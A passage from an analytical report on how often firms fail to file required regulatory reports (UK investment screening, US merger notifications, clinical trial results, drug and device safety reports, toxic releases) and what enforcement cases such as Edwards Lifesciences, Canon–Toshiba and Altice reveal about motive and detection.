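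The government also identified 42 potential offences of completing a deal without approval, down from 60. This count is separate from the 42 applications for retrospective validation, but the two may overlap, because a firm that applies is admitting that it completed a deal without approval. The government fined nobody and instead asked the parties for assurances that they had taken steps to prevent a repeat. Norton Rose Fulbright's *NSI Act Annual Report 2025-26* calls this policy lenient. Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *It's that time of the year again*, wonder how long it will be before the government makes an example of someone.

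Unlike the CFIUS figures, these can be used to calculate roughly what share of known notifiable deals failed to get approval in time. If the two counts describe the same deals, the government knows of 42 failures against 1,135 mandatory notifications, or 3.6 per cent of the combined total. If the counts do not overlap at all, it knows of 84 failures, or 6.9 per cent. Both percentages leave out failures that nobody has noticed. They are also imprecise, since some of the failures may date from earlier years and the offences are only "potential".

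The UK Government's *Report on the National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* confirms that an unapproved deal is void, so British firms face a risk even without fines. Until the parties obtain retrospective validation, the buyer has paid for shares it does not legally own.

In the economic models, a firm bears the cost of unwinding a deal only if the authority finds out. But a void deal can cost the firm money even if the authority never notices. When the firm later wants to sell the company it bought, or borrow against its shares, lawyers for the new buyer or lender have good reason to ask whether the original purchase was approved. If it was not, the cheapest solution may be to report it. Banks and future buyers therefore do some of the government's inspection. This would help explain why dozens of firms a year report themselves to an authority that has not been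 fining them, although some may have found an honest mistake and wanted to correct it.

Making unfiled deals void probably does less to deter a buyer who pays in cash and plans to keep the company indefinitely. It is also of little use for incident reports, because there is no transaction to cancel.

The British counts also hint that the deals firms fail to file are more likely to need intervention. The government issued nine final orders, which block a deal or attach conditions to it. Norton Rose Fulbright reports that three concerned deals that nobody had notified, two followed retrospective applications, three followed mandatory notifications and one followed a voluntary notification. That is about one order for every 21 retrospective applications (two of 42), compared with about one for every 380 mandatory notifications (three of 1,135).

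One would expect that gap if firms were more likely to skip a filing when they had more to lose from review. But two orders are weak evidence, and either could have come from an application made the previous year. The gap might also have an innocent cause, for example if buyers in newer technologies are both more likely to raise security concerns and less likely to know the rules.

Retrospective applications fell by about a quarter while total notifications rose by 16 per cent. Clifford Chance takes the fall as a sign that firms are getting used to the duty, which is plausible for a regime that began in 2022. Norton Rose Fulbright suggests that more parties may be realising that the regime covers their deals. But applications might also fall because firms have seen several years pass without a fine and decided that an old mistake is not worth reporting. The government plans to exempt some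 internal reorganisations from the duty, which could lower future counts even if firms are no more careful.

### Corrective merger filings in the United States

US merger law does not void unreported deals, but parties that discover they failed to report one are supposed to make a corrective filing. The FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report* for the 2025 fiscal year, which ended that September, counts 31 of these filings. The FTC and the Department of Justice received 32 the year before.

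| Fiscal year | Corrective filings | Transactions reported | Corrective filings per 1,000 transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 41 | 3,520 | 12 |
| 2022 | 74 | 3,152 | 23 |
| 2023 | 22 | 1,805 | 12 |
| 2024 | 32 | 2,031 | 16 |
| 2025 | 31 | 2,006 | 15 |

The numbers were similar in earlier years. The agencies received 39 corrective filings in 2013, according to JD Supra's *Hart-Scott-Rodino 2013 Annual Report*, and 21 in 2019, according to Perkins Coie. In all the years mentioned here except 2022, the count was between about 20 and 40. It peaked at 74 in 2022 and fell to 22 the next year. The peak came a year after companies reported a record number of transactions, so some of those filings may correct mistakes that firms made during the boom and discovered later.

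The ratio in the last column should also be read with caution. Buyer and seller usually each file, so if corrective filings also come in pairs, the 31 filings could represent as few as 16 deals. As a share of the 3,851 ordinary filings in 2025, they come to 0.8 per cent rather than 1.5 per cent.

The more serious problem is that the agencies' policy on penalties affects who makes a corrective filing. In 2025 a party in breach could owe up to $53,088 for each day of the violation, or about $19.4 million for a year. The agencies generally don't seek a penalty from a party that failed to file inadvertently, so long as it files promptly after discovering the mistake, gives an acceptable explanation and has not broken the Act before. This is even more generous than the discounts that Kaplow and Shavell's model calls for.

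The policy lets firms that forgot to file admit it with little consequence. It offers much less to a firm that knew it should file and chose not to, since that firm would have to explain itself in a signed letter and could not honestly call its failure inadvertent. Most corrective filings are therefore for mistakes, at least as the parties describe them. A year may have few corrective filings because lawyers were careful or because firms did not go back and check.

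Fines are much rarer than corrective filings. The agencies brought one civil penalty case in 2021 and two in 2022, according to the FTC, then two in 2024 and three in 2025. In those four years, they brought eight cases and received 178 corrective filings. Only one of the three 2025 cases alleged a failure to file; the other two concerned gun-jumping and a false certification. In 2023, when the FTC recorded only 22 corrective filings, the maximum daily penalty was already above $50,000. The maximum hardly changed over the next two years while corrective filings rose by almost half, so something else must have caused the increase.

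### Why the counts do not give a compliance rate

Counts of unfiled deals show where officials look and how well they choose which deals to examine. Bristows' *NSIA Report No. 5* describes six non-notified deals that the British government called in after monitoring the market. Three of them ended in final orders that year. CFIUS requested a filing in about one inquiry in seven. Both authorities seem to be finding deals that matter to them, so a firm with a sensitive deal should not assume that officials are not looking.

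The 31 corrective merger filings in 2025 do not show what share of due filings firms miss, because that share depends on how many unreported deals eventually come to light. If each corrective filing represents one deal and half of all unreported deals come to light, there would be 62 unreported deals alongside 2,006 reported ones, and firms would have missed 3 per cent of the filings due. If only one in ten comes to light, there would be 310 unreported deals and the share missed would be 13 per cent. At one in 50, there would be 1,550 and the share would be 44 per cent. The count of 31 is equally consistent with all three shares, though the last is hard to believe for large public mergers.

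Authorities could narrow the range with information they already hold. Suppose officials find 30 unfiled deals by searching a database, tips from the public reveal 20, and ten deals are on both lists. The search found half of the deals that the tips revealed, which suggests that it finds about half of all unfiled deals, so the total is around 60. The two lists together contain 40 different deals, so officials have missed about 20. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in the same way, by catching and marking some animals and seeing how many of them turn up in a second catch.

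The method assumes that a deal's chance of being in the database is unrelated to its chance of prompting a tip. That is unlikely here, because a well-publicised takeover tends to be on both lists and a quiet minority investment on neither, so the estimate would be too low. It would still be better than a count from a single source, but CFIUS does not publish how many deals came from each source or how many came from more than one.

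## Studies that match drug, trial and device reports against other records

Unlike merger and investment authorities, researchers studying clinical trials have a public list of the reports that are due. The sponsor of a covered trial must register it on ClinicalTrials.gov within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. The entry shows when the results are due, normally a year after the last data on the main outcome are collected, so researchers can calculate a compliance rate.

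Researchers have no list of the safety reports that companies should have filed on drugs and devices. Each filed report gives the date the company learned of the event and the date the FDA received the report, so researchers can count the reports that arrived late, but not those that never arrived.

### Trial results owed to the public register

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked every trial on the register as of 16 September 2019. Congress made posting results mandatory in 2007, but lawyers and researchers disagreed for a decade about which trials the requirement covered. A rule that took effect in January 2017 settled this with criteria that correspond to fields on the register, so a computer program could apply them. DeVito and colleagues started with 316,342 registered trials and removed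 those outside the law, those whose results were not yet due and 666 whose sponsors had permission to delay, which left 4,209 trials with results due.

Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 of these trials (40.9 per cent) and late for another 964, bringing the total reported to 63.8 per cent. They had submitted no results for the other 1,523. The median trial took 424 days to report, 59 days over the limit.

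These figures probably make sponsors look more compliant than they were. DeVito and colleagues left out trials when the register lacked the information needed to decide whether the law covered them, and they assumed the last day of the month when an entry gave only the month of completion. The study also did not assess the quality of the results, so a poor report submitted on time counted as compliant. Some sponsors may have looked late only because their entries were wrong, but the law makes sponsors responsible for their entries.

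Companies were more likely to report on time than universities, hospitals and other non-industry sponsors outside the US government. After adjustment for the type of trial, the sponsor's experience and other factors, their odds of doing so were about three times as high. If 30 per cent of the other sponsors' trials were reported on time, about 57 per cent of similar industry trials would be. Companies' odds of reporting at any time were 1.6 times as high. Federal agencies had the worst record, with 31.4 per cent of their trials reported on time.

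Experience mattered more than the type of sponsor. The odds of reporting on time were almost 12 times as high for sponsors with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest. If the least experienced sponsors reported 15 per cent of their trials on time, the most experienced would report about 68 per cent of similar trials on time.

Companies submitted many of their results just before the deadline. Once a trial was overdue, however, an industry trial was more likely than a non-industry one to stay unreported. Academics may miss the date because they are slow, but a company with staff to track its deadlines has fewer innocent reasons for missing one, so its overdue trials may include more that it has abandoned or would rather not publish. The study cannot distinguish between slowness, abandonment and reluctance to publish.

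### Trial reporting before and after 2019

The figures for earlier years look far worse. Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues (2015), in *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*, identified 13,327 trials that ended between 2008 and August 2012 and were likely to be covered by the law. Only 13.4 per cent had reported within 12 months, and 38.3 per cent had reported at any time in the five years studied. But the law was still unclear, and a manual check of a sample suggested that about 45 per cent of the industry trials did not have to report. Excluding those trials could nearly double industry's measured rate, even with no additional reports. The rise from 13 to 41 per cent therefore overstates how much sponsors improved.

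Some of the improvement was real. George Tidmarsh, who later headed the FDA's drug centre, co-wrote a January 2025 study comparing reporting before and after the 2017 rule. He writes in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity* that reporting rates rose, especially for trials funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, but many trials still broke the rules.

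On-time reporting has hardly changed since the rule took effect. *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements* (Ramachandran, Morten and Ross, 2021) cites estimates that about 60 per cent of trials missed the deadline and more than 30 per cent had still not reported. Industry sponsors did better than universities but complied fully in only 43.2 per cent of their 3,951 trials. By September 2022 almost 14,000 trials had been due to report, and the share reporting on time that year was 37.5 per cent.

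The most recent official figure comes from an internal analysis that the FDA (2026) announced in April. It found no submitted results for 29.6 per cent of the trials that were past their deadline and highly likely to be covered. This is lower than the 36.2 per cent that DeVito and colleagues found in 2019, but the two samples may not match. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that the agency did not disclose the period it examined or how many of the trials tested drugs rather than devices. A count of missing results also does not distinguish trials that reported three years late from those that reported on time.

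Results also come late for drugs that reached the market. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued 6,763 studies linked to new drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that results took more than a year on average to appear. A few very late studies can raise the average, and results appear only after a quality check, so this does not mean that most sponsors were in breach.

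The gap between public and private sponsors is wider in France. The registers had results within three years for 69 per cent of private-sector trials completed there in 2021 and 21 per cent of public-sector trials, according to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026).

### The unused fine

The FDA can fine a sponsor that fails to post trial results, but only after giving notice. It usually begins with a Pre-Notice, a letter warning that it will check the trial again after 30 days. If the results are still missing and the agency decides that the sponsor has broken the law, it must issue a Notice of Noncompliance, which gives the sponsor another 30 days. Swann's FDA training slides, *ClinicalTrials.gov*, put the fine at up to $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding, plus up to $10,000 for each day the failure continues after those 30 days. The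 agency adjusts both sums for inflation. Sponsors can also lose federal grants or face an injunction or prosecution.

At the unadjusted rate, a sponsor that ignored a formal notice for a further year could owe more than $3.6 million. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in over $4 billion by September 2019. But the FDA could not have collected that sum just by billing the sponsors of overdue trials, because the daily fine starts only after a formal notice.

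In practice, sponsors have paid no penalties. In July 2026, a table on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed eight formal notices, the earliest from April 2021, and no penalties against the recipients. In October 2026, the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting*).

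Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, petitioned the FDA in 2023 to send at least 250 Pre-Notices a year and to fine sponsors that ignored its formal notices. The FDA (2024) refused both requests. It said that its staff had more urgent work and that a fine requires evidence, witnesses and a possible hearing before a judge, followed by up to two rounds of appeal. It also argued that no software can reliably identify which trials are covered, so staff have to check confidential documents by hand. DeVito and colleagues had written software for roughly this purpose, but it had to leave out trials whose status depended on confidential information, and a fine has to survive a challenge in court.

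The FDA's inspections suggest much better compliance than the register does. In more than 430 inspections of sponsors between 2017 and October 2023, the agency found few failures to comply. The sponsors it inspects may be unusually well organised, and when a sponsor fixes a problem quickly, the agency has nothing to pursue. Inspections and complaints together led to fewer than 5 per cent of its Pre-Notices. The agency finds most suspect trials by analysing the register and its internal files.

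In economic models of self-reporting, a firm skips a filing because the authority may never find out. In this case, anyone with an internet connection can see that results are missing, so detection is likely, but the expected fine is close to zero. A sponsor that cared only about fines could wait for two warnings, file before the second one ran out and pay nothing. Two-fifths of sponsors' trials still met the deadline, which suggests that fines are not the main reason sponsors file.

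### How sponsors respond to warnings

Most sponsors that receive a warning post their results. Ramachandran and colleagues used freedom of information requests to obtain all 58 Pre-Notices that the FDA sent between 2013 and April 2021, 57 of which concerned missing results. By August 2021, more than 90 per cent of those 57 recipients had reported the missing information, and those that did so after the letter took a median of about three weeks. Califf, who was FDA commissioner when he wrote *The Importance of Clinical Trial Transparency and FDA Oversight*, gives a similar rate for more than 100 letters and adds that all five formal notices sent by then had led to a resolution.

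Ninety per cent is high compared with an on-time rate of 41 per cent, but neither count has a comparison group, and some recipients would have filed anyway. The FDA also chose whom to warn. It has closed some cases without getting any results, for instance because the company no longer existed. A randomised trial of email reminders, covered later, is a more reliable test.

If a sponsor can produce overdue results within three weeks of receiving a letter, the work was probably almost finished or easy to finish, and the sponsor had lacked a reason to do it sooner.

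Ramachandran and colleagues (2021) also found that most letters went to companies and none to federal agencies, although NIH had many overdue trials of its own. They suggested that the FDA use a list of problem entries that NIH already kept up to date, and that NIH withhold grants from universities that do not report. Losing a grant may threaten a university more than a fine the FDA has never imposed.

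The agency has since become more active. It had sent 232 Pre-Notices by April 2026 (Wicks and Clissold, 2026, *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*), about three-quarters of them in the last five years. It also agreed to the campaigners' request to publish the letters. On 30 March 2026 it sent informal reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, over ten times the number covered by its formal warnings in 13 years. Some of those sponsors may have submitted results that were still awaiting the quality check.

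### Late reports of serious drug reactions

*Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, a comparison of five major regulators, calls the 15-day deadline for reporting serious and unexpected reactions the most harmonised part of post-market drug monitoring. A multinational company therefore has little excuse for not knowing the deadline.

Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic (2015), in *Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events to the US Food and Drug Administration*, measured how often companies met the reporting deadline. For about 1.6 million reports that the FDA received between 2004 and 2014, they counted the days between the company learning of the event and the agency receiving the report. About 10 per cent, or some 160,000, were late, and around 40,000 of those involved a patient's death.

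Companies were more likely to report late when the patient had died, although public safety requires the opposite. This is consistent with companies delaying the reports most likely to damage a product, but deaths can also take longer to investigate because the company may be waiting for hospital records or an autopsy. The rule lets companies send what they have and follow up later, which makes waiting for records a weaker excuse but doesn't prove that companies delayed on purpose. China's regulator addresses the problem by requiring a preliminary notice within 24 hours of any death that a marketed drug may have caused.

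The study relies on the date each company gave for learning of an event, so a company that reported late could look punctual by giving a later date. It also leaves out reactions that companies never reported. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions* describes several such cases. In one, lawyers discovered in 2010 that the maker of gadodiamide, a dye used in medical scans, had a 1993 report of widespread scarring in mice given the product. The makers of four other drugs paid $1.7 billion in criminal fines, partly for failing to tell the FDA and doctors about serious reactions. These cases were chosen for their severity, so they can't be used to estimate how often companies conceal reactions.

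### Late device reports

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, BMJ, 2025) applied the same method to medical devices. It covers about 4.4 million reports from some 3,000 manufacturers on events between September 2019 and the end of 2022. Most reports concerned malfunctions, about a third concerned injuries, and fewer than 14,000 concerned deaths.

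Manufacturers filed 71 per cent of the reports within the 30-day limit, 4.5 per cent between 31 and 180 days, and 9.1 per cent after more than 180 days. The remaining 15 per cent had missing or impossible dates. Of the reports with usable dates, about 16 per cent were late.

Two-thirds of the late reports were more than five months overdue. Delays that long are less likely to come from slow paperwork than from a backlog, from complaints that staff wrongly classed as not reportable and later reviewed, or from a decision to hold reports back. A company that struggled to finish its paperwork in 30 days would file many reports on day 35 or 40.

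Three manufacturers accounted for 55 per cent of the late reports, and 13 devices accounted for about half. These are not necessarily the least punctual firms, since a company with millions of devices in use also files far more reports on time. But the FDA could remove more than half of the late reports by getting three companies to fix their procedures, which is much easier than policing 3,000.

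The three bodies of evidence can't be compared directly, because only the trial study counts filings that were never made. The table therefore also gives the share of filed trial results that sponsors filed on time.

| Duty | Time limit | On time, as a share of all filings due | On time, as a share of filings received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial results | 1 year | 41% | 64% |
| Serious, unexpected drug reactions | 15 days | unknown | about 90% |
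| Device deaths, injuries and malfunctions | 30 days | unknown | about 84% of those with usable dates |

On the like-for-like measure, companies file safety reports on time more often than sponsors file trial results on time, even though they have far less time to do it. Safety reports are routine work for a permanent department, while a trial's results are due only once, often after the team has moved on to other work. The 90 per cent is still an upper limit on compliance, because it leaves out reactions that companies never reported. If companies had failed to report one serious reaction for every four they reported, the true on-time rate would be 72 per cent.

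### Factories and the Toxics Release Inventory

The closest equivalent for chemicals is the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of the toxic substances that US factories release each year. A plant in a covered industry with at least ten full-time employees generally has to report if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in other ways. A business directory can list plants and their staff numbers, but not how much of each chemical they handle, so researchers cannot calculate a compliance rate as they can for trials.

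In *Noncompliance in Environmental Reporting*, Brehm and Hamilton (1996) studied what kinds of facilities in Minnesota failed to file. They concluded that ignorance of the duty explained the failures better than deliberate evasion did. That is consistent with how the rule works, since a small manufacturer has to add up a year's use of each listed chemical to learn whether it must report.

A filed report can still contain wrong numbers. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the emissions plants reported with readings from EPA's air monitors. Large falls in reported emissions did not always come with similar falls in the monitor readings. They also checked the first digits of the reported figures against Benford's law, a pattern found in many large sets of measurements, in which about 30 per cent of the numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than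 5 per cent with a 9. The reported figures for lead and nitric acid did not follow it.

Neither test can prove that a particular plant misreported its releases. A monitor picks up pollution from every source nearby, including traffic and plants too small to report, and the law lets companies estimate their releases, so rounding could distort the digits. Still, the result is a reason to doubt any measure of compliance that checks only whether a form was filed.

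### What the pattern suggests about causes

Announcing the 2026 reminders, FDA commissioner Marty Makary said that companies far too often suppress unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers in the field, accept that this may happen in a few cases but say that most reporting failures they see come from missed deadlines, staff turnover, confusion over who was responsible, or a sponsor that no longer exists. Lawyers who act for sponsors have reason to prefer that explanation, but the data on trials mostly support it.

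Federal agencies and sponsors with few trials have the worst reporting records. This suggests that bad news isn't the main cause, because sponsors with a share price to protect would then have the worst records. Tidmarsh describes a second 2025 study in which large companies again did better than academic medical centres, and credits the companies' regulatory departments. A company that runs hundreds of trials has someone whose job is to file results, while a hospital researcher may file them only once in a career.

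Concealment explains some of the evidence better than disorganisation does. Reports of deaths arrive late more often than other drug reports, and overdue results from industry trials are especially likely to stay unreported. It is quite possible that disorganisation causes most failures to file while concealment causes a disproportionate share of the harmful ones. Testing this for trials would require knowing the results that sponsors have not published.

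Large filers look reliable in the trial data but account for most late reports in the device data. Both findings can be true because the first is about rates and the second is about totals. A manufacturer that files a million reports, 10 per cent of them late, produces 100,000 late reports, while a hundred small firms that each file 100 reports, half of them late, produce only 5,000 in total. An authority that wants fewer late reports should therefore start with the large manufacturer, but it cannot ignore the small firms if it is worried about missing a rare and dangerous fault.

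Most sponsors still missed the deadline after the 2017 rule set out exactly which trials were covered, so a clear duty helps less than one might hope. But having a duty at all may make a large difference, even without fines. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020 the register lacked results for about 90 per cent of the universities' trials that had finished more than 395 days earlier. American law covered only four of the unreported trials, and neither British nor EU law required the universities to post summary results for the others. DeVito and colleagues found results missing from 36 per cent of the trials that American law did cover. The comparison is rough, because those trials included many by large companies while the British ones were all academic, but the mix of sponsors alone is unlikely to explain so large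 a gap.

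## What enforcement cases show about motive and detection

Matching one set of records against another shows which filings are missing, but rarely why. Enforcement cases are better evidence of motive, because investigators can demand a firm's emails, draft contracts and legal advice. But the US cases here all ended in settlements, so no court tested the government's account of the firms' motives.

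### How the fines add up

The maximum daily fine under the HSR Act normally rises with inflation every January. It did not rise in 2026, because a government shutdown had prevented officials from producing the price data for October 2025. OMB, the White House budget office, therefore told agencies in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* to keep the 2025 amounts, so the HSR maximum is still $53,088 a day.

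The count of days starts when the buyer acquires the shares and stops when the waiting period on a corrective filing ends. A buyer that notices its mistake the day after closing and files at once still accumulates about 30 days, for a maximum fine of $1.6 million. One that takes a year to notice accumulates about 395 days, for a maximum of $21 million, and the seller can owe another $21 million. The maximum doesn't depend on the size of the deal, so a $21 million fine is 15 per cent of the price of a $140 million company but 0.1 per cent of the price of a $20 billion one.

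The EU instead bases its maximum fine on the firm's turnover. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its total turnover for failing to notify a merger, and up to 10 per cent for carrying it out too early. It must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, but it has no published formula. Collins (2023), an Advocate General who advises the EU's highest court, defended this vagueness in *Altice Group Lux v Commission*. He argued that if firms could work out the fine precisely, they might treat it as one more cost of the merger. Firms in the economic models do this, but a firm that cares only about averages could do the same with an unpredictable fine by using its best guess of the amount. An unpredictable fine deters more than a predictable one only if firms dislike risk or overestimate what they will pay.

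### An investor who reported himself

Ryan Cohen, the chairman of the retailer GameStop, began buying shares in the bank Wells Fargo in 2016. On 22 March 2018 he bought another 562,077 shares, which took his holding above $168.8 million, the HSR threshold that applied to him. He should have filed and waited before making that purchase.

An investor with 10 per cent of a company or less does not have to file if he holds the shares "solely for the purpose of investment". Cohen held less than 10 per cent, but six weeks before the purchase he had emailed the bank's chief executive with suggestions for the business and reasons to give him a board seat. The government considered him ineligible for the exemption because of that email. He lobbied for a seat until at least April 2020 and kept buying shares until that September.

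Cohen had not been caught when he made a corrective filing in January 2021, almost three years after the purchase. In its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2024), the US Department of Justice accepted that the violation was inadvertent and credited him for reporting himself, but it still wanted a penalty. It argued that not knowing the law was no excuse, because someone who makes very large purchases on the open market has to decide actively to make each one.

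Cohen agreed to pay $985,320. According to the FTC, the maximum penalty when he made his corrective filing was $43,792 a day. The violation lasted 1,063 days, so he could have owed about $46.5 million. A&O Shearman's *Recent HSR enforcement action underscores that the FTC is not playing games* puts the penalty at 2.1 per cent of the maximum. The penalty equals exactly 22.5 days at the full rate, and about 0.6 per cent of a holding worth $168.8 million.

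The discount is large, but a firm deciding whether to come forward might also notice that Cohen paid almost $1 million over a mistake the authorities might never have found. The matter also took years to resolve. The government sued in September 2024, three years and eight months after he came forward, and the final judgment came in May 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. v. Ryan Cohen*.

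Other wealthy individuals have settled similar cases over shares in companies they knew well. Mitchell Rales agreed to pay $720,000 over shares in Colfax and Danaher (US Department of Justice, *United States v. Mitchell P. Rales*, 2017). Clarence Werner agreed to pay $486,900 over shares in Werner Enterprises (US Department of Justice, *United States v. Clarence L. Werner*, 2022).

### Deals arranged to escape review

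In 2024, Edwards Lifesciences, an American medical device company, set out to buy two small companies, JC Medical and JenaValve. They were the only firms running US clinical trials of a replacement heart valve for aortic regurgitation. According to the US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), Edwards worried that a merger review would delay the JC Medical purchase, particularly while it was also negotiating to buy JenaValve.

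In 2024, a purchase below $119.5 million needed no filing. The seller, Genesis MedTech of Singapore, valued JC Medical at $125 million to $150 million and would not accept a price below the threshold. In April 2024, JC Medical proposed closing the gap by having Edwards pay $115 million for the company and separately invest in Genesis. It sent the terms for both in a single email, which made clear that they were parts of one transaction. Edwards completed the purchase on 22 July 2024, agreed to buy JenaValve the next day, and paid Genesis $25 million for non-voting shares in August.

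The deal would have reached the filing threshold if just $2.7 million of that $25 million was disguised payment for JC Medical, because Edwards had already agreed to pay $115 million plus later payments with a stated value of about $1.8 million.

Squire Patton Boggs' *The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obtains record US$12 million penalty* reports that the FTC discovered the missed filing during an in-depth investigation of a separate deal. That deal was presumably the JenaValve purchase. Edwards had told JenaValve that the JC Medical deal escaped review because it was "below the threshold! Intentional", so it had sent the most damaging statement in the case to a company whose own sale the FTC was about to investigate.

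The government sued and settled in July 2026, two years after the purchase. Edwards agreed to pay $10 million and Genesis $2 million. The violation had lasted 722 days, so at $53,088 a day the maximum penalty was $38.3 million for each company, consistent with the figure of more than $38 million in Davis Polk's *FTC secures record-breaking fines for failure to file HSR*. Edwards paid about 26 per cent of its maximum and Genesis 5 per cent. Together they paid about 9 per cent of the $140 million that changed hands. The FTC describes their $12 million total as the largest penalty ever for failing to make an HSR filing. The previous record was $11 million, set in 2016, according to Weil's *Mind the Threshold*.

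Edwards told MedTech Dive that it had complied with the law. In January 2026, a court stopped Edwards from buying JenaValve, but the company kept JC Medical.

Under rule 801.90, the HSR rule against avoidance devices, a deal's substance decides whether a filing is due. The agencies have used the rule only occasionally since the late 1980s, when they applied it to investors who had investment banks buy shares on their behalf. They also applied it to Canon's purchase of Toshiba's medical business. Toshiba needed to sell before its financial year ended on 31 March 2016, which left no time for a review. Canon paid $6.1 billion up front for options and a single non-voting share, while a shell company paid a nominal sum for the voting shares. Canon filed later, obtained clearance and exercised the options that December. The agencies alleged that Canon had owned the business since March, because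 only Canon stood to gain or lose from it. In 2019 Canon and Toshiba agreed to pay $2.5 million each, a combined 0.08 per cent of the price.

After the Canon and Toshiba case, FTC staff wrote that Toshiba's wish to get its money quickly may have been legitimate, but that getting it quickly was still a direct benefit of delaying the filing. The case did not depend on suspecting either company of wanting to harm competition.

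### NVIDIA and Groq

Rule 801.90 is also at issue in a dispute about AI chips. In December 2025 NVIDIA, the dominant supplier of AI processors, agreed to pay $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to technology from Groq, which designs chips for running AI models. Groq's founder, president and core engineers took jobs at NVIDIA. The companies did not file under the HSR Act. In March 2026 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NVIDIA's chief executive to ask whether the companies had chosen this structure to avoid antitrust scrutiny. The senators argued that the licence would be worth much less to anyone else now that the people who could develop the technology had left.

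Under the FTC staff's legal test, a deal's structure is an avoidance device if the benefit that motivates it comes from avoiding or delaying the filing. If the benefit is unrelated to filing, such as a tax saving, the missing filing is a side effect and the deal is lawful.

The law firm HSF Kramer defends the companies. The FTC has long held that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset under its rules, whatever the price, and hiring people has never required a filing. Groq still exists, runs a cloud service and can license the same technology to others. In the cases the government has brought, someone was secretly acting as an agent, or the buyer paid before clearance for something it would formally own later. HSF Kramer finds neither here. It also argues that parties may price a deal just below the threshold, even specifically to avoid filing, because they really are buying less than the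 threshold amount. On that view, Edwards would have been safe if $115 million had been the whole price.

The rule has two steps, and the senators' questions mostly concern the first, whether NVIDIA chose the structure to escape review. Even if it did, the agencies would then have to apply the Act to the substance of the deal, and if the substance is a licence and some employment contracts, there is still nothing to file. They would need to show that NVIDIA had in effect bought the company, for instance because the licence was exclusive in practice. HSF Kramer concedes that this could happen if a licensor dissolved after granting the licence. Also in March 2026, the agencies requested comments on whether to change the rules for such deals, which suggests some doubt that the present rules cover them.

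Based on public information, the NVIDIA deal looks more like lawful avoidance than a failure to make a required filing, though emails like those in the Edwards case could change that. If a court found a violation, the daily fine would hardly matter, since a full year of it would cost each company $19.4 million, about 0.1% of what NVIDIA paid.

### Taking control too early

Some firms file but start taking control of the target before the waiting period ends. On 26 July 2021 the oil producer Verdun agreed to buy a competitor, EP Energy, for about $1.4 billion. The companies filed as required, but their contract immediately gave Verdun and its sister company, XCL, a say over EP's drilling plans and much of its routine spending. XCL halted EP's new drilling so that it could control future development. EP then ran short of oil to deliver, as the companies had predicted, and the contract made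 the buyers cover the cost. The buyers also dealt directly with EP's customers and received its sensitive commercial information.

This went on for 94 days, until the companies amended the contract. At the daily maximum of $46,517 then in force, the penalty could reach $4.37 million per party. The settlement treated the two buyers as one party and EP as another, so the maximum was $8.7 million. The companies agreed to pay $5.7 million, about 65 per cent of the maximum according to the US Department of Justice's *Response of Plaintiff United States to Public Comment* (2025). Gibson Dunn (2025) calls this a record for gun-jumping, coming a few months after Legends Hospitality settled similar allegations for $3.5 million. The payment was still only 0.4 per cent of the purchase price.

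The government has not explained how it learned of the conduct. The most likely source is the companies' own filing, because merging firms must submit their agreement and the offending clauses were in it. Even so, the government did not sue until January 2025, more than three years after the conduct ended.

Altice, a telecoms group, made a similar mistake in Europe. In December 2014 it agreed to buy PT Portugal for about €7.4 billion. It notified the European Commission in February 2015 and received clearance that April. But from the first day, the contract gave Altice a veto over PT Portugal's senior appointments, prices and many of its contracts, and Altice used these powers. The Commission opened an investigation in March 2016 after reading about this in the press, according to IEU Monitoring's *The General Court dismisses Altice Europe's action against the Commission decision* (2021).

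Altice said that such clauses were standard practice, that the law was unclear, and that it had hidden nothing, since it had given the Commission the draft contract. Collins was not persuaded. Documents from the time showed that Altice had ignored advisers' warnings about gun-jumping.

In 2018 the Commission imposed two fines of €62.25 million each, together about 0.5 per cent of Altice's turnover. Altice argued that it had failed to notify in time for only one day but had acted early for 137, so a proportionate fine for the first offence would be no more than €450,000. The EU courts rejected this argument. A lower court cut the notification fine by 10 per cent because Altice had told the Commission about the deal before signing. In November 2023 the Court of Justice reduced that fine again because the Commission had not explained it properly, as Cleary Gottlieb's *European Court of Justice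 Confirms Altice's Gun-Jumping Violation* (2023) reports. The final total, reached almost nine years after Altice signed the contract, was about €115 million, or 1.6 per cent of the price.

### Illumina's withdrawn fine

Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, agreed in 2020 to buy Grail, the developer of a blood test for cancer, for about $8 billion. Grail had no sales in Europe, so the deal fell below the EU's turnover thresholds. The Commission learned of it from a complaint that December. It then invited national authorities to refer the deal to it and opened a review, which triggered the standstill obligation.

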